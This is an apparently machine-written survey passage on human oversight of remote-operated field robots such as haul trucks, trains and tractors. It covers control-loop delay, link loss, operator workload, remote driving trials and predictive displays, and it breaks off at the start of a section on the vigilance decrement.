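# Human oversight of semi-autonomous field robots: control centres, dispatch and the limits of operator intervention

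## How a control centre oversees machines in the field

A field robot is a machine that moves and works outdoors, on the ground, on water or in the air, in conditions its designers do not control. Examples include driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines, unmanned tractors, patrol vehicles, drones and armed ground vehicles. Few carry a crew. People watch them from a control centre, which may be a room of screens in a distant city or a tablet at the edge of the field. The operator is the person there who watches the robots and can intervene.

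Most field robots are semi-autonomous, meaning they do part of their task alone and depend on a person for some decisions or situations. ISO's safety standard for farm machines, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), uses the term for machines that run some functions autonomously for part of their working cycle while a person controls others. For instance, a tractor might hold its line across a field without help but need a driver at the gate. The standard omits the car industry's six levels of automation because farm machines and their functions vary too widely for that scale.

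People still oversee field robots because the machines encounter situations their designers did not foresee. Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021) gives the example of a dog-shaped trailer moving down a motorway at the speed of traffic, which a car's software may classify as an animal. Remote operators are supposed to handle such cases, but they can do so only if they see the problem, understand it and respond effectively before it causes harm. Much depends on what their screens show, how much time and which controls they have, and how the machine behaves if the operator or the connection fails.

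### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a boulder has rolled onto a mine road ahead of a driverless truck, and the truck's sensors have failed to detect it. A camera on the truck records video. An onboard computer compresses the video, because raw footage would overwhelm most radio links, and sends it to the control centre. Another computer there decompresses it and displays it on a screen. The operator notices the boulder, realises that the truck will hit it and presses a stop button. The command travels back over the link, and the truck begins to slow only after its controller has processed the command and engaged the brakes.

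Engineers split the delay in this loop into two parts. Glass-to-glass delay runs from the camera lens to the operator's screen, and motion-to-motion delay runs from the operator's hand to the machine's matching movement. Their sum is the round-trip delay, which excludes the operator's thinking time.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in both directions between a remote operator and a research car in Luxembourg. Motion sensors recorded when the operator's steering wheel and the car's steering wheel began to turn. When the car's wheel moved, a small lamp lit up in front of the car's camera, and a light detector on the operator's screen recorded when the lamp appeared there. The median round trip was 498 milliseconds over a commercial 5G network and 516 over 4G.

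Provost and colleagues attribute only about 25 milliseconds of that half second to the radio network, counting both directions, compared with roughly 120 to the camera and 270 to the car's steering mechanism. They estimated the two larger figures by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. A truck at 15 metres per second covers less than 40 centimetres in 25 milliseconds, but nearly 6 metres in the 390 milliseconds attributed to the camera and steering. For a machine built like this car, a better camera and a quicker actuator would help far more than a faster network. However, the car was parked, and the test covered steering, not braking. The link is likely to be slower and more erratic when a vehicle moves through patchy coverage.

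Figures for network speed alone therefore make a system look faster than it is. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) notes that the camera's frame rate and the encoding and decoding of the picture can all add significant delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) used a simpler test, which compared a running clock in front of a vehicle's camera with the clock shown on the operator's screen. The picture arrived about 202 milliseconds late on average, enough time for a vehicle at 30 km/h to move 1.7 metres. The paper judged the system fit for remote driving below 20 km/h. Driving trials have also measured how delay makes steering harder.

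The control loop loses information as well as adding delay. At a 2004 workshop on military robots, summarised in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), speakers noted that limited bandwidth restricts the detail a vehicle can send, and that ground vehicles need more detailed imagery than aircraft because their surroundings are less predictable. Video also leaves out cues that a driver in the cab could notice, such as a vibration or the smell of hot brakes. The Australian mining guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant*, from NSW Resources, warns that losing this sensory awareness makes it harder to identify a developing fault before it becomes a serious incident.

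### The operator's five powers

An operator can watch a machine, assist it, drive it, stop it or dispatch it. The car industry has standard terms for watching, assisting and driving, but stopping and dispatching matter just as much in mines, on borders and in war.

When an operator watches a machine, information flows only from the machine to the operator, as pictures and status reports. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) calls this remote monitoring and describes the operator's ability to intervene as very limited. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control methods for automated vehicles at road works, ranks it as the lowest level of operator involvement, below assistance and driving.

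In remote assistance, the operator gives advice or approves a plan, and the machine still steers itself. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) illustrates how this differs from remote driving with the example of a double-parked car. A driverless vehicle behind it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals the operations centre. An operator providing assistance might confirm that the way is clear or approve a path, and the vehicle would then drive itself round the car, whereas a remote driver would steer it round.

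Remote assistance is poorly suited to emergencies, and the standards writers do not intend it for them. BSI (2023), the British standards body, says that assistance does not include the driving task, the fallback when automation fails or any immediate safety-critical intervention. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, describes assistance as guidance without direct control, and expects the vehicle to bring itself into a low-risk condition when it exceeds its design limits. An operator who gives assistance is usually helping a machine continue its trip, often when the machine has already stopped.

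In remote driving, the operator is inside the control loop, steering, accelerating and braking over the link, so the round-trip delay applies to every correction. The takeover is the moment when control passes from machine to operator. The vehicle need not have any automation of its own, as Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, and this becomes important when the link breaks.

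A stop command needs very little data and no driving skill. It can work over a link too poor for remote driving if the operator already knows of the danger. But an operator who relies on video to spot the danger needs a clear picture first, so a poor video feed often makes the stop command less useful.

Dispatch means sending a waiting machine to a place or a task, often because a sensor has raised an alarm. One US Army concept at the 2004 workshop paired an aircraft that detects a change on the ground with a ground vehicle that drives itself to the spot. *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a small version of such a decision. A robot stood near a door and compared successive camera images. When it detected motion, it sent the operator a picture with the moving area marked and asked whether this was an intruder and whether it should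 follow. The operator had to judge from that picture whether the alarm was real.

Fong and colleagues suggest that if the operator does not reply in time, the robot might follow the suspect until someone orders it to stop. That may be harmless for a small robot with a camera, but it is much more serious for a strike force (a group of machines sent out together to attack or suppress a target), because an operator's failure to reply would then count as permission.

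### When the link fails

When the link breaks, the control centre loses all five powers at once. The machine then has to enter a safe stop, the condition it adopts by itself when it loses its link or cannot continue. Usually it stands still, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle, land or fly home. Western Australia's mining code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), lists systems that "fail to the safe state" among the controls that limit the damage when something goes wrong. The code does not apply to remote operations centres.

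Machines commonly treat the link as lost, and brake, when no message has arrived from the control centre for a set interval. A short interval causes needless halts whenever the signal drops briefly, but a long one lets the machine run on with nobody in charge. At 15 metres per second, a machine travels 15 metres for every second it waits before braking.

Stopping after a lost connection is not safe everywhere. Brettin and colleagues examined a remotely driven car that loses its link in town and brakes to a halt while another car follows close behind. The driver behind has no warning because a lost connection is invisible from outside. The researchers took about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight urban road and simulated the leader suddenly braking at 3.41 m/s². When the following driver needed 2 seconds to react, 49% to 73% of the scenes ended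 in a collision, depending on the model of the driver. When the leader braked half as hard, the range fell to 19% to 35%.

These shares of simulated scenes cannot be used as crash rates, because the simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often somebody is following closely. They do show that gentle braking protects the people behind but puts those in front at greater risk, since the car needs more room to stop. A car without its own automation may also leave its lane before it stops, because nothing on board can steer it.

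Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a partial remedy, the free corridor. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed at that instant, and the operator must keep this path clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor may be impossible to keep free on a narrow or winding street, while a short one forces hard braking and brings back the risk of a collision from behind. For mines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends separating autonomous machines from crewed ones where possible, which leaves fewer people who could hit a stationary truck.

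### How far a machine travels before it halts

With a working link, the operator's chance of preventing a collision depends on distance. A machine keeps its speed while the picture travels to the operator, while the operator reacts and while the command travels back. Then it brakes. The distance it covers from the moment the hazard comes into the camera's view is

d = v(t_delay + t_human) + v²/2a

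where v is the speed, t_delay the round-trip delay, t_human the operator's reaction time and a the rate of braking. The first term grows in proportion to speed and the second with its square. The formula assumes steady braking on level ground.

The table applies it to a tractor moving at 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) and a haul truck moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). In both cases the delay is 0.4 seconds, the operator reacts in 1.6 seconds and the brakes slow the machine at 2 m/s². These values are illustrative. The reaction time is a little shorter than the 2 to 2.5 seconds that Brettin and colleagues take from the literature on drivers, and the braking is gentle.

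| Distance covered | Tractor, 3 m/s | Haul truck, 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| During the round-trip delay (0.4 s) | 1.2 m | 6 m |
| While the operator reacts (1.6 s) | 4.8 m | 24 m |
| While braking | 2.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Total with an attentive operator | about 8 m | about 86 m |
| Added by 10 s of inattention | 30 m | 150 m |
| Total after 10 s of inattention | about 38 m | about 236 m |

A link with no delay would cut the distance the truck travels from 86 metres to 80, while an operator who looks at another screen for ten seconds would add 150 metres. The operator's attention can therefore matter far more than the link, although a bad link can still impair an attentive operator's steering.

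The formula also gives the truck's maximum speed for a given recognition distance. If the operator can recognise a boulder on the screen only from 50 metres away, the truck must go no faster than about 10.7 metres per second, or 38 km/h, for a stop command to arrive in time. At its full speed of 15 metres per second, the truck would hit the boulder even if the operator never looked away.

Ten seconds is a plausible assumption. To intervene, an operator needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. In the boulder example, the operator must see a grey shape on the road, understand that it lies in the truck's path and foresee the collision. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that situation awareness can suffer when operators have too much to do and also when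 they have too little, because bored people grow complacent. They report that an operator can take seconds or even minutes to recognise a problem. People also become worse at noticing rare events as a watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Supervision experiments have measured such lapses.

A haul truck travelling at 54 km/h covers 900 metres in one minute. A person who watches a fast machine for hours cannot be its main protection against sudden obstacles, so the machine has to detect most of them itself. Operators have more time to intervene when the machine is slow, when a problem develops gradually, or when the machine detects a problem and reports it while stationary.

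### How many machines one person can oversee

An operator who watches a single truck saves little labour over a driver in the cab. Control centres become economical when one person looks after several machines. The number that one operator can handle before machines start waiting for attention is the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure on a simple observation: a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities involved. Neglect time is how long a robot can be expected to go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person can expect to spend bringing it back to its best. Then

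fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing the time a robot runs alone by the time it needs help gives the number of other robots the operator can serve in the meantime. Adding 1 for the first robot gives the fan-out. If each machine works for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up a tenth of the operator's time. The operator can help nine others during those 18 minutes, so the fan-out is ten.

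Crandall and colleagues treat this number as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. In the example, ten machines at 2 minutes each would occupy the operator for the whole 20-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven machines would already bring the operator to 70%.

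The formula also assumes that machines need help one at a time, which is seldom true. If each of ten machines needed help at random a tenth of the time, then whenever one called, there would be a 61% chance that at least one other needed help too. When three call together, the third waits four minutes. A tractor in a safe stop loses only working time during that wait, but a machine still moving towards a hazard needs help sooner.

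Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. An average wait of one minute cuts the fan-out in the example from ten to seven, and a wait of four minutes cuts it to four. They count both the time a machine waits in a queue behind others and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed a problem. They tested this in a simulation where one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Even when the system was highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%.

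Interaction time also varies. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood break it into choosing which robot needs help, recalling that robot's situation, working out a solution and entering the command. With more robots, operators have more to survey and more situations to recall, so each intervention takes longer. Olsen and Wood's first estimates of neglect time were too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to cope. A high neglect time can also be misleading because, as Olsen and Goodrich note, it can be lengthened just by making the robot slower.

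Early field practice could fall far below the bound. At the 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported that experimental ground vehicles had operated autonomously about 88% of the time, with human interventions of 1 to 3 minutes. Taken at face value, this gives a fan-out of about eight. Other speakers at the workshop described using two soldiers for one robot in Afghanistan, one to control it and one to watch their surroundings, and nine operators for one robot that explored abandoned mines. The formula counts only the attention that the robot demands, so it leaves out work such as watching the surroundings.

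Software can put simultaneous requests in order. Fong and colleagues' system ranked questions from two robots by urgency and showed the most critical one first. The ranking did not guarantee an answer, however. In a separate study with eight volunteers and a single robot, some people left the robot's questions unanswered for long periods during precise driving because the interface made them stop steering to reply.

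Another approach is to pool the staff. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* examines what aviation researchers call m:N operations, in which a team of m pilots shares N aircraft. A free pilot can take a request that would otherwise wait, but may need time to learn what that aircraft has been doing.

### What a successful rescue needs

The operator can save the truck from the boulder only if the link is working, the operator notices the problem, enough time remains for a command to take effect, and the operator chooses the right action. Some actions, such as braking in front of a following vehicle, can themselves do harm.

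Suppose the link works in 99% of emergencies. When it works, the operator notices in 90% of cases. Of the problems noticed, 90% leave enough time, and in 95% of those the operator acts correctly. The chance of a rescue is then

0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76

These numbers are invented for illustration, but the same calculation works with others. Although each of the four steps looks reliable, at least one fails in about one emergency out of four. A flawless link would raise the success rate only to 77%, whereas an operator who noticed everything would raise it to 85%.

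Each figure is conditional on the steps before it, and figures from easy conditions do not apply in hard ones. A dust storm can weaken the radio signal, hide the boulder and slow the operator's understanding all at once. Adding machines has a similar effect. If a larger fleet lowered the chance of noticing to 0.7 and the chance of having enough time to 0.8, the operator would succeed in only 53% of emergencies, even with the same radio link.

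The machine has to handle any emergency the operator doesn't resolve. If its own sensors and brakes dealt with nine in ten of the failed rescues in the first calculation, about 2% of emergencies would still end badly. That success rate would be optimistic for the boulder, because the operator had to step in only after the truck's sensors had missed it.

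## Remote driving trials: what delay does to control

Research on delayed remote control began with robot arms. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell measured how long volunteers took to grasp a small block using a remote manipulator with delays of up to 3.2 seconds (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*). The volunteers took longer as the delay grew, but they still managed the task.

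Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and made the next one. Each wait lasts at least one full delay, so with a two-second delay, ten waits add at least 20 seconds to a task.

Moving and waiting preserves accuracy but takes longer, and it works only if the operator is free to pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, people began to move and pause when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. When the researchers imposed a pace that ruled out pausing, tracking errors kept growing, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. Driving in traffic imposes a similar pace, because the operator cannot stop after every turn of the wheel. Ji,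 van den Boom and colleagues (2024) have proposed stabilising the vehicle by adding an automated form of a related strategy, act-and-wait, to the remote operator's control.

### Why a late picture makes a vehicle weave

Suppose a remotely driven vehicle is one metre left of its intended line, and the round-trip delay is half a second. The operator steers right, and the vehicle drifts back at one metre per second. After one second it is on the line, but the operator's screen still shows it to the left. The operator sends the command to straighten on seeing the vehicle reach the line, but by the time the command takes effect, the vehicle is half a metre too far right. The operator then steers left, and the delay makes the vehicle overshoot the line by half a metre on the other side, so it weaves even though each correction suited the picture on the screen.

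The overshoot in this example is the sideways speed multiplied by the delay, so an operator who steers half as hard overshoots half as far. A simple model from control theory shows when the weaving dies out. If e is the vehicle's distance from the line, and the operator makes it drift back at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, then

de/dt = −k · e(t − τ)

where τ is the delay and k is the strength of the correction. When kτ is below about 0.37, the vehicle returns to the line without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 1.57 each swing is wider than the last. With k at 1 per second, the vehicle remains stable up to a delay of 1.57 seconds. An operator who corrects three times as hard loses control at about 0.52 seconds.

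Real vehicles are harder to control than the one in this model, because turning the wheel changes the heading first and the position only later. The operator's reaction time also adds to τ. Higher speed makes control harder still, because the same steering angle moves a faster vehicle sideways more quickly and so raises k. Operators can compensate by slowing down, steering gently or, if they know how long the delay is, straightening the wheel before the screen shows the vehicle back on its line.

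### How much delay people tolerate

Short delays seem to do little harm in simple driving. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, had volunteers drive a simulated vehicle round a 622-metre loop with six bends, as fast as they could while keeping near the centre line. Eight people produced valid results. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, their lap times, accuracy and steering effort did not differ significantly from those without delay, though eight people are too few to rule out a small effect. At 400 milliseconds they took about 16 seconds longer per lap and strayed further from the centre line. In a run at 800 milliseconds, the vehicle overshot after a turn and took a long time to settle.

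A software driver reached its limit more abruptly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulator runs in which a lane-keeping program steered from delayed pictures. The program kept its lane reliably up to a one-way picture delay of about 150 milliseconds, but its completion rate collapsed beyond 225 milliseconds. The collapse came sooner when commands were also delayed. These results suggest that control can fail suddenly as delay increases, but the figures should not be used as thresholds for human operators, because the program followed fixed rules and a person can learn to anticipate.

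People may compensate for delays without noticing them. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports three simulator experiments with 114 participants, who drove through a town and along faster country roads with delays between 74 and 289 milliseconds. Hazards included a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers told 26 people how much delay they had and concealed it from the other 88. Only three of the 88 said they thought the delay had changed, and two of the three were competitive online racers. The rest put any difference down to practice, tiredness or stiff controls. They adapted their driving about as much as the people who knew.

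In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a Stockholm laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres away. They followed lines, drove a slalom, reversed to a loading dock and parked, with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. Most noticed a change at the longest delay and felt that the steering had become more sensitive. One person noticed no difference. The track had no other traffic, and repeated laps in all four experiments let people learn what was coming, so remote driving on an unfamiliar road would probably go worse than these results suggest.

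*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) used a simulator to test delays closer to those of the Luxembourg research car, whose round trip took about half a second. The 25 participants faced situations that an automated car might not be able to handle, such as roadworks, a rolling obstacle and a faulty level crossing. The equipment had a round-trip delay of 413 milliseconds, measured from a steering input to the visible response. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds and tested each delay with both a coarse and a better picture. They also ran a best case with no added delay and a much sharper picture.

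With the longer delay, the operators reversed their steering more often, as the overshoot account predicts. Average speed was around 23 km/h and barely changed when the picture was reasonably good, but it was significantly lower than in the best case when the longer delay was combined with the coarse picture. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent at the longer delay, but they were so rare that the plausible range runs from a fall of about 30% to a more than sevenfold rise. The study therefore cannot show that the extra delay was safe.

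Its evidence on workload is also mixed. The operators reported more mental demand and effort in the worst condition than in the best. The paper also reports a faster heart rate under longer delay, but its table shows the interval between heartbeats lengthening, which implies a slower one.

Jernberg and Andersson found proposed limits of 170, 250, 300 and 500 milliseconds in earlier reviews, along with broad agreement that continuous driving becomes impossible above 700. The limits differ partly because the tasks differ. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues that found no significant harm to driving at 150 milliseconds but clear harm at 300 when people steered between pylons. In simpler or slower tasks, people often coped with 300. Studies also measure delay differently. Some report only the picture delay, while others report the full round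 trip or only the delay they added. A single legal limit in milliseconds would mean little unless it also specified the speed, the task and the points between which delay must be measured.

### What experience changes

Most laboratory volunteers are beginners, but commercial remote driving has produced some evidence about learning. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 14,292 kilometres of training drives in Las Vegas by Vay, which delivers rental cars by remote driving and employs Hans. A safety driver sat in each car and could override the remote operator. Over 16 months, errors by 25 trainees led to 183 such interventions, or one every 78 kilometres.

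Most interventions were minor. In 104 cases, the car would have committed a small traffic offence or made someone else react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. The intervention rate fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. The routes had speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, and the company drove only in daylight when it was not raining.

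Braking caused more trouble than the theory of weaving suggests. Eleven of the 19 operators who answered a questionnaire found braking hard, mainly because they could not feel the car slow down and had difficulty judging speed and distance on a screen. Late braking for signs was among the main reasons for interventions. The study did not vary the delay, so the effect of delay cannot be separated from the effects of a flat picture or a lack of sound or motion.

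Experience reduces these problems but does not remove them. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers and interviewed four. Some felt they had adapted to the delay after one or two drives, others after two months, and one thought the brain needed up to six months. Eleven of the 16 found the work more stressful than sitting in a car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. Most preferred sessions of about an hour. All of them had stayed in the job and agreed to take part, so the results may understate how hard the work is.

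### Ninety-two runs on a Dutch railway

Trains need no steering, so a railway trial can show which difficulties of remote driving remain when a vehicle cannot weave. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial by the Dutch passenger railway NS and the train builder CAF. Between June and September 2025, drivers in an office in Utrecht made 92 remote runs between Hengelo and Enschede, about 120 kilometres away. The aim was to move trains between stations and yards without sending a driver to fetch them.

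The runs covered about 750 kilometres in 18 hours on an eight-kilometre line with ordinary traffic and speeds of up to 125 km/h. All the remote drivers were qualified train drivers, but none had driven remotely before. Each began the day with three training runs. A safety driver in the cab could brake at any time.

The picture usually reached Utrecht 150 to 200 milliseconds after the camera captured it, with occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds. At full speed the train travels 5 to 7 metres during the usual delay and about 42 metres during a peak. These distances exclude the time a command takes to reach the train and the brakes take to respond. Even so, the team judged the delay short enough for normal driving, and the staff on board thought the remote drivers controlled the train safely.

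The connection ran over a public mobile network. The train braked to a halt automatically if it received no signal from the control centre for two seconds, or if network trouble delayed the signal by more than that. At 125 km/h it could travel almost 70 metres before braking began. In one run the link dropped for a few seconds and the train stopped. On another day the link failed repeatedly at the same place, which made remote driving impossible. The team eventually discovered that phones at a music festival with 17,500 visitors near Enschede station had overloaded the network. Braakman and colleagues recommend reserving network capacity for remote trains, since ordinary coverage tests on a quiet day would not have revealed the problem.

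The most serious error had little to do with delay. A remote driver passed a yellow signal without noticing it and then approached a red one. The driver hesitated over its colour, decided it was yellow and told the crew so. The safety driver braked harder and stopped the train at a safe distance. The remote driver later admitted to overconfidence, having driven less cautiously after receiving a compliment. In another case, a safety driver intervened when a colleague in Utrecht failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal, which warns that the track ahead may be occupied. The trial's summary lists only one safety intervention, but its detailed results describe both.

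The cameras contributed to the confusion. The engineers had chosen fast industrial models to shorten the delay, but their small sensors handled strong contrasts poorly, and the cameras made red and yellow harder to tell apart. At some exposure settings, lit signals seemed to flicker or go out. In a small side test, the safety driver in the cab could identify approaching signals earlier than the remote driver. A slower camera with better colours might have been safer on this line, where drivers rely on signal colours to know whether to stop.

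The drivers also had difficulty stopping precisely. At Kennispark station they had to halt beside a sign that disappeared from the camera's view as they approached, and some runs ended more than 20 metres away from it. The average error was only 0.3 metres, apparently because overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. Several drivers reached 132 km/h on a 125 km/h line and blamed not being able to feel their speed. Three reported a heavier load of information to process, which did not ease during the day, and two had symptoms that suggested mild motion sickness.

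The trial shows that a person can drive a train remotely at main-line speed when everything works. It provides much less evidence about driving without someone on board. After the first day, the safety driver took over the button that confirms the driver is alert, because its awkward position in Utrecht kept triggering emergency braking. The team also did not stage equipment failures or emergencies.

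### Constant delay, varying delay, frozen video and total loss

Operators adapt best to a constant delay, because they can learn how far ahead of the picture to act. If the delay varies, they correct too early or too late. In the earlier example, an operator who has learned to straighten the wheel 0.2 seconds early will still overshoot by 0.4 metres when the delay jumps to 0.6 seconds. If the delay returns to 0.2 seconds after the operator has adjusted to 0.6, the next correction will stop short.

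*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* cites several earlier experiments that support this reasoning, in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Hardin and colleagues' literature review concludes that variation in delay can be the largest contributor to high workload, and that it also lengthens tasks and worsens lane keeping. Yet most simulator trials, including those of Trautmannsheimer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, still hold the delay constant during each drive, so they are likely to overstate how well people can drive a vehicle over a mobile network. Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding back the pictures that arrive sooner, but then every picture is shown as late as the slowest.

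When video freezes, the picture keeps getting older while commands may still reach the machine. An operator looking at a frozen image of an empty road may keep driving after someone has stepped onto it. A safety system that checks only for signals from the control centre would miss this fault because those signals keep arriving, so the vehicle or the operator's desk also has to check the age of the pictures. None of these trials deliberately froze the video and measured the response, so they provide no direct evidence of how dangerous frozen video is compared with other faults.

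Total loss of the link is the worst of the four for control because the operator has none left. It was also the only network fault that made remote driving impossible in the Dutch trial. One of the professional drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed felt "completely disempowered" until communication returned. However, a machine can easily detect a lost link and stop. While the operator is still driving, the evidence suggests that varying delay does more harm than a constant delay of similar length, and the machine may not warn the operator about it.

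### Slower driving, predicted positions and waypoints

The simplest remedy for delay is to drive more slowly. In the road test that *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* describes, the vehicle's steering sometimes lagged behind the operator's by as much as 750 milliseconds. In that time a vehicle travels 4 metres at 20 km/h and 10 metres at 50 km/h, which helps explain why the researchers set their speed limit at 20 km/h.

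In the Las Vegas data, when operators braked harshly because they had reacted late to a stop sign or red light, they had been driving faster than 12 mph (19 km/h) in 89% of cases. This also suggests that a lower speed limit could help, but it does not prove that one would have prevented these events, since Hans and Adamy do not say how often drivers approached at such speeds without difficulty. The professional drivers interviewed by Hardin and colleagues favoured a speed limit that adjusts automatically to the state of the network. Such a limit would allow normal speeds on a good connection, but it would have to drop before a worsening connection caused the operator trouble.

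A predictive display compensates for the delay in the video. Software uses the latest commands and a model of the vehicle to estimate its current or upcoming position, then draws that position over the delayed image. The operator can then straighten the wheel when the drawn vehicle reaches the line. In an experiment with 57 participants, cited by Zhang and colleagues, Dybvik and colleagues found that a simple predictive display improved performance by 20%. The benefit depends on how well the model matches the vehicle, and a tractor with a full trailer on wet ground moves differently than it does unladen on a dry road.

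Such a display predicts the movement of the operator's own vehicle but shows everyone else where they were when the camera filmed them. Some researchers hope to generate the whole scene as it should look now. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests existing video-generating models for this purpose. It notes that earlier attempts to synthesise future frames typically dealt with structured settings and did not check whether their timing was accurate in dynamic settings such as driving. A pedestrian generated in the wrong place could be worse than one shown late, because the operator would have no reason to doubt the image. Hardin and colleagues found that most companies did not seem to use predictive displays or similar compensation.

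Another approach moves the fast steering corrections from the operator to the vehicle. *Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) proposes sending the vehicle a stream of target poses, each a position and a heading, instead of steering angles. An onboard controller steers from one pose to the next, using fresh measurements to correct errors immediately. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) compared this method with a Smith predictor, a controller that uses a model of the vehicle to cancel the delay. The simulations covered tight corners, slippery roads and crosswinds at 14 to 26 km/h, with delays that varied between 250 and 350 milliseconds. With target poses, the delay had a negligible effect on how well the vehicle followed its path. Simulated drivers chose the poses, so the result does not show how well people could choose them.

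Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea with their eight volunteers. The operators used an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, while a program on the vehicle predicted their intended path from recent commands and a laser scan of the surroundings, then steered along it. The table compares direct steering with this method. The last column shows what share of the performance lost to delay the method recovered, averaged over lap time, distance from the centre line and steering effort.

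| Delay | Extra lap time with direct steering | Lost performance recovered by path prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 2 s (not significant) | none |
| 400 ms | 16 s | 30% |
| 600 ms | 23 s | 49% |
| 800 ms | 29 s | 41% |
| 1,000 ms | 40 s | 27% |

At best, the program removed half of the harm that delay did to driving. At a delay of 200 milliseconds it had almost nothing to correct, and its own errors made driving slightly worse. At long delays it had to predict further ahead, and its predictions were less accurate. In a separate check of predictions one second ahead, about 6% ended more than a metre from the path the driver actually took, which could put a vehicle into the next lane.

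Target poses and predicted paths also do not shorten the delay before the operator sees a new hazard. If a child runs into the road, the operator still finds out late, and the vehicle will accurately follow its planned path into danger unless it reacts to its own sensors.

### Commands instead of a steering wheel

Remote assistance leaves all the manoeuvring to the vehicle. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface on which the operator of an automated vehicle chooses commands such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" or "Progress Slowly". The operator can also draw a route or tell the vehicle that an object is harmless. Because the vehicle does the steering, a half-second lag delays only the start of a manoeuvre.

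Fourteen experts tried the design. Twelve were experienced operators of unmanned ground vehicles, mostly from the army. They worked through three situations: a police roadblock, a busy junction and a fallen tree. Thirteen thought guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. One expert expected it to suit seven cases out of ten and manual driving to suit the other three.

These are experts' opinions of a mock-up. They clicked through 175 prepared screens in a web browser, with no moving vehicle and no delay, and nobody performed the same tasks with a steering wheel for comparison. The experiment measured neither speed nor safety, so it did not test Tener and Lanir's argument that commands are quicker and safer than remote driving.

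Several experts could not tell whether the "Progress Slowly" command would move the vehicle a fixed distance or keep it going until they intervened. If it keeps going, the operator has to watch for the moment to stop it, and delay matters again. Another expert pointed out that a route drawn on a map stays fixed while the traffic around it moves. One felt less in control than with a steering wheel. The design also assumes that the vehicle can usually recognise why it is stuck and offer suitable commands. When it can't recognise the problem, the operator must work it out from the video and may have to drive. Tener and Lanir therefore keep a steering wheel and pedals at the same desk, and a control centre that uses them still needs a link good enough for driving.

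## Supervision experiments: attention, alerts and the decision to intervene

A remote driver is constantly busy, but most control-centre operators monitor machines that seldom need them and only occasionally have to decide whether to intervene. Psychologists were studying this kind of monitoring long before robots existed.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were trained and clearly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for these operators, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. In his laboratory, volunteers watched a clock-like pointer and reported the rare occasions when it made a double step.

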